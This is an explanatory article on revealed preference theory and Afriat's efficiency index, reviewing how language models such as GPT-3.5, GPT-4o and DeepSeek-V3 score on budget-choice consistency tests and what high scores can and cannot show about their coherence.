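# What revealed preference efficiency scores show about the coherence of AI systems

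## How budget choices become an efficiency score

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer an agent's preferences from its choices. Paul Samuelson founded the theory in 1938. In 1967, Sydney Afriat developed a test of whether one stable set of preferences could have produced every choice in a finite list of purchases, given the prices and the amounts bought. An efficiency score between 0 and 1 measures how close the choices come to passing the test, with 1 meaning a full fit. Economists have applied tests of this kind to supermarket shoppers, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons, and since 2023 to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

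Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between two investments 25 times, with new rates of return each time. They repeated the exercise 100 times and found an average score of 0.998. Scores for later models vary. On the same kind of task, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reported averages of 0.953 and 0.980 for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.000 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A model is coherent if its choices fit one stable set of preferences across the situations in question. Whether a high score shows this depends first on what the score measures, and then on which situations those are.

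### Budgets, prices and revealed preference

A budget task is a choice of how to divide a fixed budget between two or more goods at stated prices. A run is a set of these choices, usually 25, that the researcher treats as coming from a single agent.

In the investment task of Chen and colleagues, an agent divides 100 points between two assets, A and B. Only one asset pays out, with a 50 percent chance for each. Each point in the asset that pays returns between 0.10 and 1 dollars, and the higher of the two assets' rates is always at least 0.50. Suppose the rates are 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. An agent that puts 90 points into A and 10 into B will receive 72 dollars if A pays and 2 dollars if B pays. A dollar from A therefore costs 1.25 points, a dollar from B costs 5 points, and the agent has spent its 100 points on the bundle (72, 2). The same arithmetic applies to any pair of goods, and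 Chen and colleagues also used money today against money in a month, money for oneself against money for a stranger, and meat against tomatoes.

Some notation makes the test easier to state. Write pₜ for the prices in task t, xₜ for the bundle the agent bought there, and p · x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. A chosen bundle is revealed preferred to every bundle that was affordable when the agent chose it. So xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if

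pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ.

If xₛ was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought xₛ and had money left for a little more of something. If x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ also counts as revealed preferred to x₃, even if the agent never chose directly between them.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles of revealed preference in which at least one preference is strict. An agent may choose x₁ over x₂ on one occasion and x₂ over x₁ on another if the two bundles cost the same both times, since it may be indifferent between them.

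A two-choice example shows a violation. At prices (1, 2) an agent buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. At prices (2, 1) it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), bought at prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (4, 2), bought at prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 |

The agent bought more of whichever good was more expensive. When it paid 10 for (2, 4), it could have bought (4, 2) for 8, and when it paid 10 for (4, 2), it could have bought (2, 4) for 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, so no stable ranking of the two can explain both choices.

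### Afriat's theorem

A utility function assigns a number to every bundle, with higher numbers for bundles the agent likes better. It rationalizes a set of choices if, in every task, the chosen bundle has a number at least as high as that of any other affordable bundle. A function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalize any set of choices, so economists usually require that near any bundle there is another that is slightly better.

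Afriat's theorem connects this idea to GARP. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes it. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)

One direction is easy to see. If a utility function explains the choices, then an option revealed preferred to another has at least as much utility. All the options in a cycle must therefore have equal utility. A strict preference would require one option to have more utility than the next, so no preference in a cycle can be strict.

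The other direction is the surprising one, because it manufactures a utility function out of nothing more than prices and purchases. If the choices satisfy GARP, it is always possible to find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each task such that, for every pair of tasks,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought in task t, and λₜ is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to the agent there. The function is then

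U(x) = the smallest, over all tasks t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ).

Take an agent that buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 10, and each would have cost 11 at the other prices, so neither bundle was affordable when the agent bought the other. GARP holds. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and for a bundle (a, b) the recipe gives

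U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10.

U is at most 0 for every bundle that costs 10 or less at either set of prices, and it is exactly 0 for both purchases. The agent has therefore behaved as though it were maximizing U.

The agent's purchases are also consistent with maximizing many other functions. Raising the λ for prices (1, 2) from 1 to 5 and keeping everything else the same gives a new function that rationalizes the two purchases just as well. But it gives a different ranking of some bundles the agent never bought. The original function ranks (6, 1) above (1, 5), with values of −2 and −3. The new one lowers (6, 1) to −10 and leaves (1, 5) at −3, which reverses the ranking. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the rationalizing utility function is not unique. A finite list of choices always leaves some comparisons open, and passing GARP does not show which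 fitting function, if any, describes how the agent would make other choices.

A pass also does not show that the agent's preferences are continuous, increasing and concave, as the theorem's utility function is. *Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference in Stata* (Demetry, Hjertstrand and Polisson, 2020) notes that these properties have no empirical content in this setting. If the choices fit any utility function under which a slightly better bundle is always nearby, they also fit one with all three properties.

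### From pass or fail to a number

GARP is a harsh test. One slip in 25 choices can fail a run, whether the slip was trivial or large. Afriat's remedy, which he set out in the early 1970s, was to ignore revealed preferences that rest on small savings. Choose a fraction e between 0 and 1 and shrink every budget to that fraction before making comparisons. Then xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if

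pₜ · xₛ ≤ e × (pₜ · xₜ).

At e = 0.9, for example, a chosen bundle beats only those bundles that were at least 10 percent cheaper. As e falls, comparisons drop out and cycles break. At e = 0 the data pass trivially. The efficiency score, which economists call Afriat's critical cost efficiency index or CCEI, is the largest e at which the choices show no GARP violation:

CCEI = sup { e in [0, 1] : the choices satisfy GARP with every budget shrunk by e }.

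Demetry and colleagues describe how a computer finds it, following methods that the economist Hal Varian developed:

1. Fix a value of e. For every ordered pair of choices, record whether one bundle is revealed preferred to the other at that level, and whether the preference is strict. A run of 25 choices has 600 such pairs.
2. Follow the chains. A standard routine, Warshall's algorithm, fills in every case where a string of direct comparisons leads from one bundle to another.
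3. Look for a violation, meaning a pair in which a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ while xₛ is strictly and directly preferred to xₜ.
4. Raise e if there is no violation and lower it if there is one, halving the remaining interval each time. Ten rounds locate the score to within about a thousandth.

Checking for GARP violations is even simpler when there are only two goods, because any set of choices that violates GARP contains two choices that violate it by themselves.

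In the two-choice example with the violation, both budgets are 10 and each rejected bundle costs 8. At e = 0.9 the budgets shrink to 9, each bundle is still strictly preferred to the other, and the choices fail. At e = 0.8 the budgets shrink to 8. Each rejected bundle then costs all of the shrunken budget, so neither preference is strict and the choices pass. The choices fail at any e above 0.8, so the score is 0.8.

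Different violations can produce the same score because the index depends only on the weakest preference in each cycle. *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives a case with two choices, each costing 1, where one rejected bundle was available for 0.5 and the other for 0.8. Shrinking the budgets to just below 0.8 removes the weaker of the two preferences and breaks the cycle, so the score is again 0.8. The 0.5 that the agent could have saved on the other choice has no effect on the score.

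Echenique's case also shows why the formula uses "sup" (the supremum, or least upper bound) rather than "the largest". At exactly 0.8 the stronger preference is still strict and the cycle remains, so the choices pass at every level below 0.8 but not at 0.8 itself. For the same reason, the score can be 1 even when GARP fails. This happens when a cycle contains a link in which the rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because shrinking the budget by any amount then breaks the cycle. Andrews proves that this has probability zero if prices come independently from continuous distributions, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice responds only to the prices and budget of its own task. For practical purposes, then, a score of 1 in a well-designed experiment means that GARP holds.

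A score below 1 is harder to interpret. According to Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, a score of 0.95 means that there is a utility function under which each chosen bundle is at least as good as any bundle more than 5 percent cheaper. Many applied papers go further and call the missing 5 percent wasted income, a reading that Echenique disputes. There is no natural threshold for a good score. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, chose a critical value of 95 percent "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and Chen and colleagues used the same cut-off to choose which runs to fit with a specific utility formula.

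Researchers often report other indices alongside the efficiency score. The values below are for the violation in the table above. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) defines the Houtman-Maks index as the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, here one of two, or 0.5. The money pump index, from *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum), is the share of spending that a trader could in principle extract from a GARP violation, here 4 out of 20, or 0.2. The minimum cost index, from *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016), is the lowest cost of breaking every cycle as a share of total spending, here 2 out of 20, or 0.1. A perfect result is 1 for the efficiency score and the Houtman-Maks index, and 0 for the other two.

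The score of 0.998 is an average over 100 runs. Of these, 95 contained no GARP violation and scored exactly 1, so the other five must have averaged roughly 0.96. The average therefore doesn't describe a typical run, and hardly any run need have scored 0.998.

### How a language model makes the choices

A language model makes a budget choice by generating text. It continues a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A "choice" of 60 points for asset A means that the token or tokens for "60" appear where the answer gives that asset's allocation. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them, so a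 lower temperature widens the gaps between them. If only two tokens have a realistic chance of being drawn and their scores differ by 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and about 88 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

Researchers have to decide how to question the model and how to handle invalid answers. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their main experiment. They first told the model to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions "that you like most", then explained the task and asked the 25 questions without interruption, requesting only the number of points for each asset. They also told the model to answer in every round, because it sometimes replied that as an AI it could not make decisions. Wang and colleagues left each model at its default temperature,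 which was 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. They asked for answers in a fixed machine-readable format, discarded refusals and answers that did not add up to 100 points, and continued until they had 25 valid answers.

They also compared two ways of putting the questions. In their standard version, the model received one task at a time, and each new prompt included the whole conversation so far. In the alternative, a single prompt listed all 25 tasks and the model answered them in one reply. Both versions keep the earlier answers in the model's context. A researcher could instead start a new conversation for each task, and any consistency among the 25 answers would then have to come from the model and its instructions. When the earlier answers are in context, the model can also reach consistency by continuing a pattern it has already begun, such as always putting 70 points into the asset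 with the higher return. The formula for the score is the same in all three designs.

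## What language models have scored

Most published efficiency scores for language models come from the budget tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023, or from close copies of them. Models have mostly scored close to 1 on these tasks, but most did much worse on a related test that used moral questions. The stronger models also score higher than people on the budget tasks, though the human and model scores are less comparable than they look.

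### GPT-3.5 Turbo in four domains

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on their four pairs of goods, which cover risk, time, social preferences and food. The model completed 100 runs in each domain, or 10,000 choices in all, at temperature 0. They also checked its understanding of the tasks with three questions per domain, such as what a given division of points would earn, and it answered each one correctly in all 25 trials.

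In July 2023 they gave the same tasks to 347 people, a representative US sample from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Only about a third saw the standard version. The rest saw prices worded differently or chose from a menu, so the human averages below come from somewhat more than 110 people.

| Domain | GPT-3.5, average score | GPT-3.5, runs without a GARP violation (of 100) | People, average score |
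|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 95 | 0.980 |
| Time | 0.997 | 89 | 0.985 |
| Social | 0.997 | 81 | 0.967 |
| Food | 0.999 | 92 | 0.963 |

The model's lead is statistically significant in every domain but small, between 0.012 and 0.036. Its violations were mild. In the social domain, the overall mean was 0.997, so the 19 runs with violations must have averaged about 0.98. The model also scored better than people in all four domains on the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices.

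Since the choices were so consistent, Chen and colleagues could estimate which preferences they fit. They used formulas that rank a bundle of amounts x₁ and x₂ by

α x₁^ρ + (1 − α) x₂^ρ.

Here α is the weight on x₁, and ρ measures how willing the agent is to give up one good for the other when prices change. At ρ = 1 and equal weights, the agent spends everything on the cheaper good, and at lower values it spreads its spending more. These are the estimates from the pooled choices:

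| Domain | x₁ | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | the larger payoff | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | money today | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | money for oneself | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | meat | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

The human estimates change a lot from one domain to the next, while all eight of GPT-3.5's estimates lie between 0.46 and 0.52. The model's estimates also varied much less from run to run than the human estimates did from person to person. The social estimates imply that if a point were worth the same to either person, people would keep about 82 of the 100 points and GPT-3.5 would keep about 52.

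Values of one half for both α and ρ correspond to a very simple rule. Suppose each point returns r dollars in asset A and s dollars in asset B, and the agent puts a points into A. With both values at one half, it maximizes √(ra) + √(s(100 − a)), up to a constant factor. The maximum is where

a / (100 − a) = r / s.

The agent divides its points in proportion to the rates of return. At rates of 0.80 and 0.20, it puts 80 points into A and 20 into B. An agent that always did this would never violate GARP, whatever the two goods were.

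GPT-3.5 did not follow the rule exactly. When the rates were 0.80 and 0.20, its sample answers to the comprehension questions included an 80/20 split with a stranger, but also a 75/25 split between today and next month and a 70/30 split between meat and tomatoes. Still, the estimates suggest that it treated a month's delay, a stranger's income and a kilogram of tomatoes in much the same way. The preferences inferred from its choices may therefore reflect the numbers in the prompt more than the goods.

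### GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models

Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each model completed 100 runs in each domain. The prompts included a worked example, comprehension questions and a hypothetical rule that one randomly selected round would count for payment.

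| | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Human averages in earlier experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

The top of each human range is the average from Chen and colleagues' 2023 sample. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored significantly higher than that sample in both domains, while Qwen did so only in the social domain. Llama scored significantly lower than people in the risk domain.

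Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from the human sample, and asked which was more likely to have come from a person. All four models passed, and simulated agents that chose at random failed. But the test compares only scores, so a model that scores 1 every time can pass if enough people also score 1, even if its choices are nothing like theirs.

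Both research groups calculated scores from valid answers only. This could inflate a model's score if the model tends to refuse, or to get the format wrong, in tasks where it would have been inconsistent. Chen and colleagues excluded refusals, which became more common at higher temperatures. Wang and colleagues collected replacement answers, but these can hardly have affected their main results, because the only invalid answers came from Llama, in a single run of the risk task. Other experiments are harder to check, because only four of the 12 published language model experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many answers were invalid.

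Two other sources give lower scores, but both have problems. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, tested agents built on o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Agents without a specialist role averaged 0.916 in one set of 100 runs and 0.850 in another. However, the paper gives GPT-3.5's average in Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiment as 0.873, far below any of the four averages they reported, so its own figures may not be reliable.

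The other source is LIRIS's *PyGAAMAS*, a software project from a French computer science laboratory. It lists perfect scores for GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and scores between 0.15 and 0.83 for another version of DeepSeek-R1. But the formula in its documentation uses the return on each point as the price, which is backwards because a higher return means a lower price. Suppose two assets return 0.8 and 0.2 per point in one round and the reverse in the next. A model that put all its points into the better asset both times would score 0.25, while a model that always split them evenly would score 1. The low scores could therefore come from sensible choices.

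### Moral survey questions as budgets

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the same theory to moral opinions. Its survey has five statements, each rated from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Another is that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits significantly.

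Survey answers differ from ordinary goods because more is not always better. Someone whose ideal answer is 2 does not want a 5. Seror therefore starts from an extreme set of answers and gives the model a limited budget for moving away from it. For example, the model might start at 0 on every statement with a budget of 12, where each step uses 2 units on the first statement and 1 unit on the others. The answers (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) use up the whole budget, so raising the first answer to 3 requires giving up two steps elsewhere, as in (3, 2, 2, 1, 1). As long as the model's ideal answers are out of reach, it has to trade one statement against another, much as a shopper trades one good against another.

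The five statements have 32 possible extreme starting points, and Seror combined each starting point with five sets of prices, for 160 rounds. Each model first gave its unrestricted answers. If these fit the budget in some round, Seror switched that round to the opposite starting point. Because models often made arithmetic mistakes, Seror had them pick from a menu of 100 sets of answers that used up the budget exactly.

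The menu is a random selection, so it may leave out the answers that a consistent model would have chosen, which can force a GARP violation. Seror therefore compared each model's efficiency score with the scores of 1,000 simulated agents that chose at random from the same menus. A model passed at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of these agents scored as high.

Seror tested 39 models in October 2024, and seven passed at the 5 percent level, two of them also at the 1 percent level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5 percent level. So at least some of the models were probably more consistent than chance, but the test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choosers. The seven included versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but also the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The estimated ideal answers of all seven were close to the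 middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06.

Seror's test differs too much from the budget tests for the contrast with their near-perfect scores to show that models are less coherent about morality than about money. It has five dimensions and 160 rounds, while the budget tests have two dimensions and 25 rounds. It also relies on long menus, and some models picked "Option 1" throughout. On the ordinary budget tasks, a menu of 11 options was enough to lower GPT-3.5's scores.

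### Models from late 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published efficiency scores on budget tasks for models released in late 2025 or 2026. Andrews reviewed GARP tests of language models in August 2026 and named only those by Chen and colleagues, Wen, and Seror. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are therefore the strongest models with reliable scores, and much more capable models have since replaced them. The newer models are unlikely to do badly on the standard tasks, given how well these two did. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes results of this kind as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, so scores from older models are a poor substitute for testing the newer ones.

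Researchers have given newer models other consistency tests, with mixed results. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between assets with stated returns and risks. The models almost never ranked the assets in a cycle, and they reliably rejected assets with both a lower return and a higher risk. But moving an option within the menu or adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one option over another.

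A post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports a more direct contradiction in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models often chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked separately. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. A budget task would not reveal it, because the model doesn't set any prices.

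### How far the comparison with people holds

The statistical tests that rank models above people treat each run as a separate person. But at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, so the 100 runs of GPT-3.5 differed mainly in their randomly drawn prices. The runs therefore test one way of choosing on 100 lists of prices, while the human sample contains more than 110 people, each with their own way of choosing and their own lapses of attention. The model's average was clearly higher than the human average of 0.980, but this doesn't show that the model was more consistent than most of the people, because a few careless people could lower the average that much even if the rest scored very close to 1.

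People also had little reason to be careful. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each person made 100 decisions. The median session lasted 30.5 minutes including instructions, which left at most about 18 seconds per decision. Everyone received $6. One person in 30 also received a bonus based on one randomly selected decision, so any given decision had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being selected. The food choices never affected anyone's pay, because a person whose selected decision was about food received a fixed $50.

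The models had nothing at stake. A prompt can describe a payment, but a model that spends 60 points on meat gets no meat. The score can still measure consistency, but the lack of stakes makes it harder to infer preferences from the choices. Economists usually justify that inference by pointing out that people have to live with what they choose.

Human scores also depend heavily on the design of the experiment. Chen and colleagues found averages from 0.81 to 0.99 in earlier work, with a mean of 0.918. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analyzed an older investment experiment with three goods and 50 budgets. The 154 participants averaged 0.870, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. Part of the reason is that adding choices to a run can lower its efficiency score but never raise it. A model's score from 25 two-good tasks should therefore be compared only with human scores from the same tasks.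 Andrews points out that larger tests would be easy to run on language models, because their answers are much cheaper to collect than people's.

Finally, the models may have learned about these experiments in training. Economists have published budget experiments for decades, and Chen and colleagues published their exact prompts in 2023, before the release of any of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested with the same tasks. Memorizing answers would not help much, because the prices are random, but a model could learn from such papers what a sensible pattern of answers looks like and score well without being similarly consistent elsewhere. Training data may also explain why GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices in a less common way. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data may have contained too little text in that form.

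## What a high score rules out and what it leaves possible

How much a high efficiency score shows depends on the test's power, which is how likely its budgets are to expose choices that do not come from stable preferences. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a short test to a ten-question multiple-choice exam, which a student might pass by guessing every answer. Power also depends on which alternative to stable preferences the researcher considers, and economists have no obvious standard alternative. An agent without stable preferences might choose at random, alternate between two sets of preferences, or drift during the session. Budgets that expose one of these patterns may miss another.

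### Random choice as the benchmark

Economists usually take random choice as the alternative to consistent choice. Stephen Bronars introduced a method for this in 1987. Simulated agents pick a random point on each budget line, with every point equally likely, and the researcher counts how many violate GARP. Chen and colleagues did this for the budgets in their 2023 experiment, and 99.9 percent of the simulated agents violated GARP.

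The test's power comes from the number of pairs of budgets. Suppose an agent spends 10 on two goods at prices (1, 2) and another 10 at prices (2, 1). It violates GARP only if it spends less than a third of each budget on the cheaper good, which a random agent does one time in nine. But 25 budgets contain 300 pairs, so a random agent almost always violates GARP at least once.

GPT-3.5's average score was 0.27 to 0.28 higher than the random agents' average in every domain, which puts the random average at about 0.72. A run that scores 0.998 is therefore very unlikely to have come from uniformly random choice.

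A pass rate can still mislead if the budgets make the test easy to pass. Predictive success, a measure Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, corrects for this by taking the pass rate and subtracting the share of all possible choices that would pass. If 90 percent of agents pass a test that 90 percent of possible choices would pass, predictive success is zero. This makes results from different sets of budgets easier to compare. The correction is tiny in Chen and colleagues' experiment because only about 0.1 percent of possible choices would pass. GPT-3.5's predictive success was between 80.9 and 94.9 percent, depending on the domain, and people's was between 43.4 and 79.0 percent. An exact pass is a strict standard for people. Fewer than half of them satisfied GARP in the food domain, even though their average score there was 0.963.

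Both measures use uniformly random choice as the benchmark, and there is little reason to expect a language model to choose that way. Chen and colleagues also tried a benchmark closer to the data. They built 10,000 synthetic agents, each with 25 choices drawn at random from those GPT-3.5 had made across its runs. They did the same with the human choices.

| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs that passed | Synthetic agents from GPT-3.5's choices that passed | People who passed | Synthetic agents from people's choices that passed |
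|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 92.1% | 61% | 4.6% |
| Time | 89% | 73.7% | 79% | 3.4% |
| Social | 81% | 74.0% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Food | 92% | 91.5% | 44% | 0.2% |

Choices from different GPT-3.5 runs were usually consistent with each other, whereas choices from different people almost never are, because people want different things. Chen and colleagues explain that the method finds few violations when preferences are alike. When a person passes, it suggests that they kept to their own preferences for 25 rounds. But GPT-3.5's answers were nearly as consistent between runs as within them, so most of the consistency in a passing run must come from a way of answering that all the runs shared.

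High power against random choice also doesn't guarantee high power against other alternatives. Echenique gives an example with three goods and an agent that alternates between two sets of preferences. In the first period it spends 98 percent of its budget on good 2, and in the second it spends 98 percent on good 3. If the prices are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1), the agent violates GARP and scores about 0.2. If the second prices are (0.1, 1, 1) instead, it satisfies GARP. The two designs differ only in which good is cheap in the second period, so random agents would fail equally often in both, and a researcher could not use Bronars's method to choose between them.

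### Four rules that always score 1

A model could follow a simple rule without evaluating the goods, and several such rules pass the test every time. The table applies four of them to the investment task, at rates of 0.80 dollars per point for asset A and 0.20 for asset B.

| Rule | Points in A | Dollars if A pays, if B pays | Utility function that the rule maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the points in each asset | 50 | 40, 10 | x₁ × x₂ |
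| Everything in the cheaper asset | 100 | 80, 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
| Equal payoffs from both assets | 20 | 16, 16 | the smaller of x₁ and x₂ |
| Everything in A, always | 100 | 80, 0 | x₁ |

Economists call the first three functions Cobb-Douglas, linear and Leontief. To see that each rule maximizes its function whatever the rates are, suppose a point returns *r* dollars in A and *s* dollars in B, and the agent puts *a* points into A.

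- **Half in each.** The function is ra × s(100 − a), or rs × a(100 − a). The rates only multiply the whole expression, so it always peaks at a = 50.
- **Everything in the cheaper asset.** The function is ra + s(100 − a). Every point moved to the asset with the higher rate raises the total.
- **Equal payoffs.** Any other affordable bundle pays less in at least one of the two cases, so its smaller payoff is lower.
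- **Everything in A.** No other division buys as many dollars from A.

Under all four functions there is always a slightly better bundle nearby, so by Afriat's theorem the choices satisfy GARP and score exactly 1. (An agent limited to whole points may have to round when equalizing payoffs, which could lower its score very slightly.) GARP has no power against these rules, whether the run has 25 budgets or 25,000.

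Someone who always splits a budget evenly behaves as if they had stable preferences, and their choices across those tasks are coherent by the definition used here, so a high score is correct. But we can't tell from the score whether an agent weighs two goods against each other or applies a formula to the numbers in the prompt. Any of the four rules would produce the same average of 1.000 that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached in the risk domain.

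A test can detect that an agent switches between rules, but a score slightly below 1 is compatible with some switching. Suppose the rates are 0.60 for asset A and 0.30 for asset B in one task, and the agent splits its 100 points equally, for a bundle of (30, 15). In the next task the rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and it puts everything in A, for (50, 0). The second bundle would have cost 83.3 points in the first task, and the first bundle would have cost 97.5 points in the second. Both costs are below 100 points, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. The agent's score on these two tasks is still 0.975, above the 0.95 that Varian chose as a critical value. Other pairs of tasks could lower the score much further.

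An agent can also get a perfect score while making plainly bad choices. Suppose asset A returns 0.20 dollars per point and asset B returns 0.80, each with a 50 percent chance of paying. An agent that always puts all 100 points in A has a 50 percent chance of 20 dollars, when it could have had the same chance of 80. GARP allows this because it treats dollars from A and dollars from B as two different goods, and an agent may prefer one good to the other. It doesn't take into account that the two assets are equally likely to pay.

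People make choices of this kind too. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) analyzed three large experiments in which people divided a budget between two equally likely payoffs, 25 times each. A substantial number of participants with a perfect score of 1 bought more of the more expensive payoff at least once. Only five of the 3,724 participants made choices that exactly fit expected utility with risk aversion, the standard economic model of such decisions. Participants with a perfect score varied as much in their distance from that model as the whole sample did. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent follows any narrower theory of good decisions under risk.

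Before these tests existed, Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that orderly demand does not require careful choice. He considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines. On average they spend half their budget on each of two goods, so they buy less of a good on average when its price rises. Almost all of these consumers would fail GARP in an experiment like that of Chen and colleagues, but their average purchases would score 1 because they follow the half-and-half rule.

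### Whether demand falls as prices rise

Chen and colleagues recognized part of this problem, noting that GPT-3.5 might have scored well by clustering its choices at the ends of the budget lines or in certain areas. They therefore checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. For each run, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the log of the relative amounts bought, ln(x_A / x_B), and the log of the relative prices, ln(p_A / p_B). The correlation is −1 if the two rankings are exact opposites and 0 if they are unrelated.

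| Domain | GPT-3.5, average correlation | People, average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.984 | −0.826 |
| Time | −0.966 | −0.788 |
| Social | −0.951 | −0.681 |
| Food | −0.992 | −0.673 |

These figures exclude the equal-payoffs rule, under which the relative amounts never change, but not the half-and-half rule. An agent that puts 50 points in each asset gets 50r dollars from A and 50s from B, so x_A / x_B = r / s. A dollar from A costs 1/r points and a dollar from B costs 1/s, so p_A / p_B = s / r. One ratio is always the inverse of the other, so the correlation is exactly −1. An agent that ignores prices would therefore do better on this check than GPT-3.5 did.

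The rule of buying only the cheaper good also produces a strongly negative correlation, since the agent switches from B to A as soon as A becomes cheaper than B. Under the remaining rule, buying only A, x_B is zero and the ratio is undefined. Chen and colleagues adjusted such choices by 0.1 percent of the budget, as Echenique, Imai and Saito had done. If the adjustment moves 0.1 points from A to B, the ratio becomes 999 × r / s, and this rule also gets a correlation of −1. The correlation may therefore not rule it out, although GPT-3.5's estimated preferences do.

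A negative correlation is weak evidence in any case. Even an agent that divided its points at random would average roughly −0.4 on these budgets, because a given number of points buys more of whichever good is cheaper. GPT-3.5 was far from that level, so it was clearly choosing in an orderly way. The check cannot identify the preferences behind the order. Under the utility formula that Chen and colleagues fitted, an agent chooses so that

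ln(x₁ / x₂) = [ln(p₁ / p₂) + ln((1 − α) / α)] / (ρ − 1).

On this logarithmic scale, the relative amounts fall in a straight line as relative prices rise for any ρ below 1, so the correlation is −1 whether the agent barely reacts to prices or reacts strongly.

The estimates of α and ρ are more informative because each of the four rules requires particular values. Putting half the budget in each asset requires ρ = 0, buying only the cheaper good requires ρ = 1, and equalizing payoffs corresponds to ρ approaching negative infinity. Putting everything in A requires α = 1 in the domains where x₁ is the amount of the first good. GPT-3.5's estimates were near one half for both parameters, so it followed none of these rules. It reacted to prices more than an agent that splits its budget equally and less than one that buys only the cheaper good.

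But values of one half correspond to another simple rule, dividing the points in proportion to the rates of return, which also gives a correlation of −1. The estimates therefore rule out the four simplest explanations for its scores but not this fifth one, which is hardly more complicated.

### What a score below 1 means

Most of GPT-3.5's runs on the standard tasks scored exactly 1, so how one interprets lower scores matters little for them. It matters more when comparing models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 0.953 and 0.980 in the risk domain.

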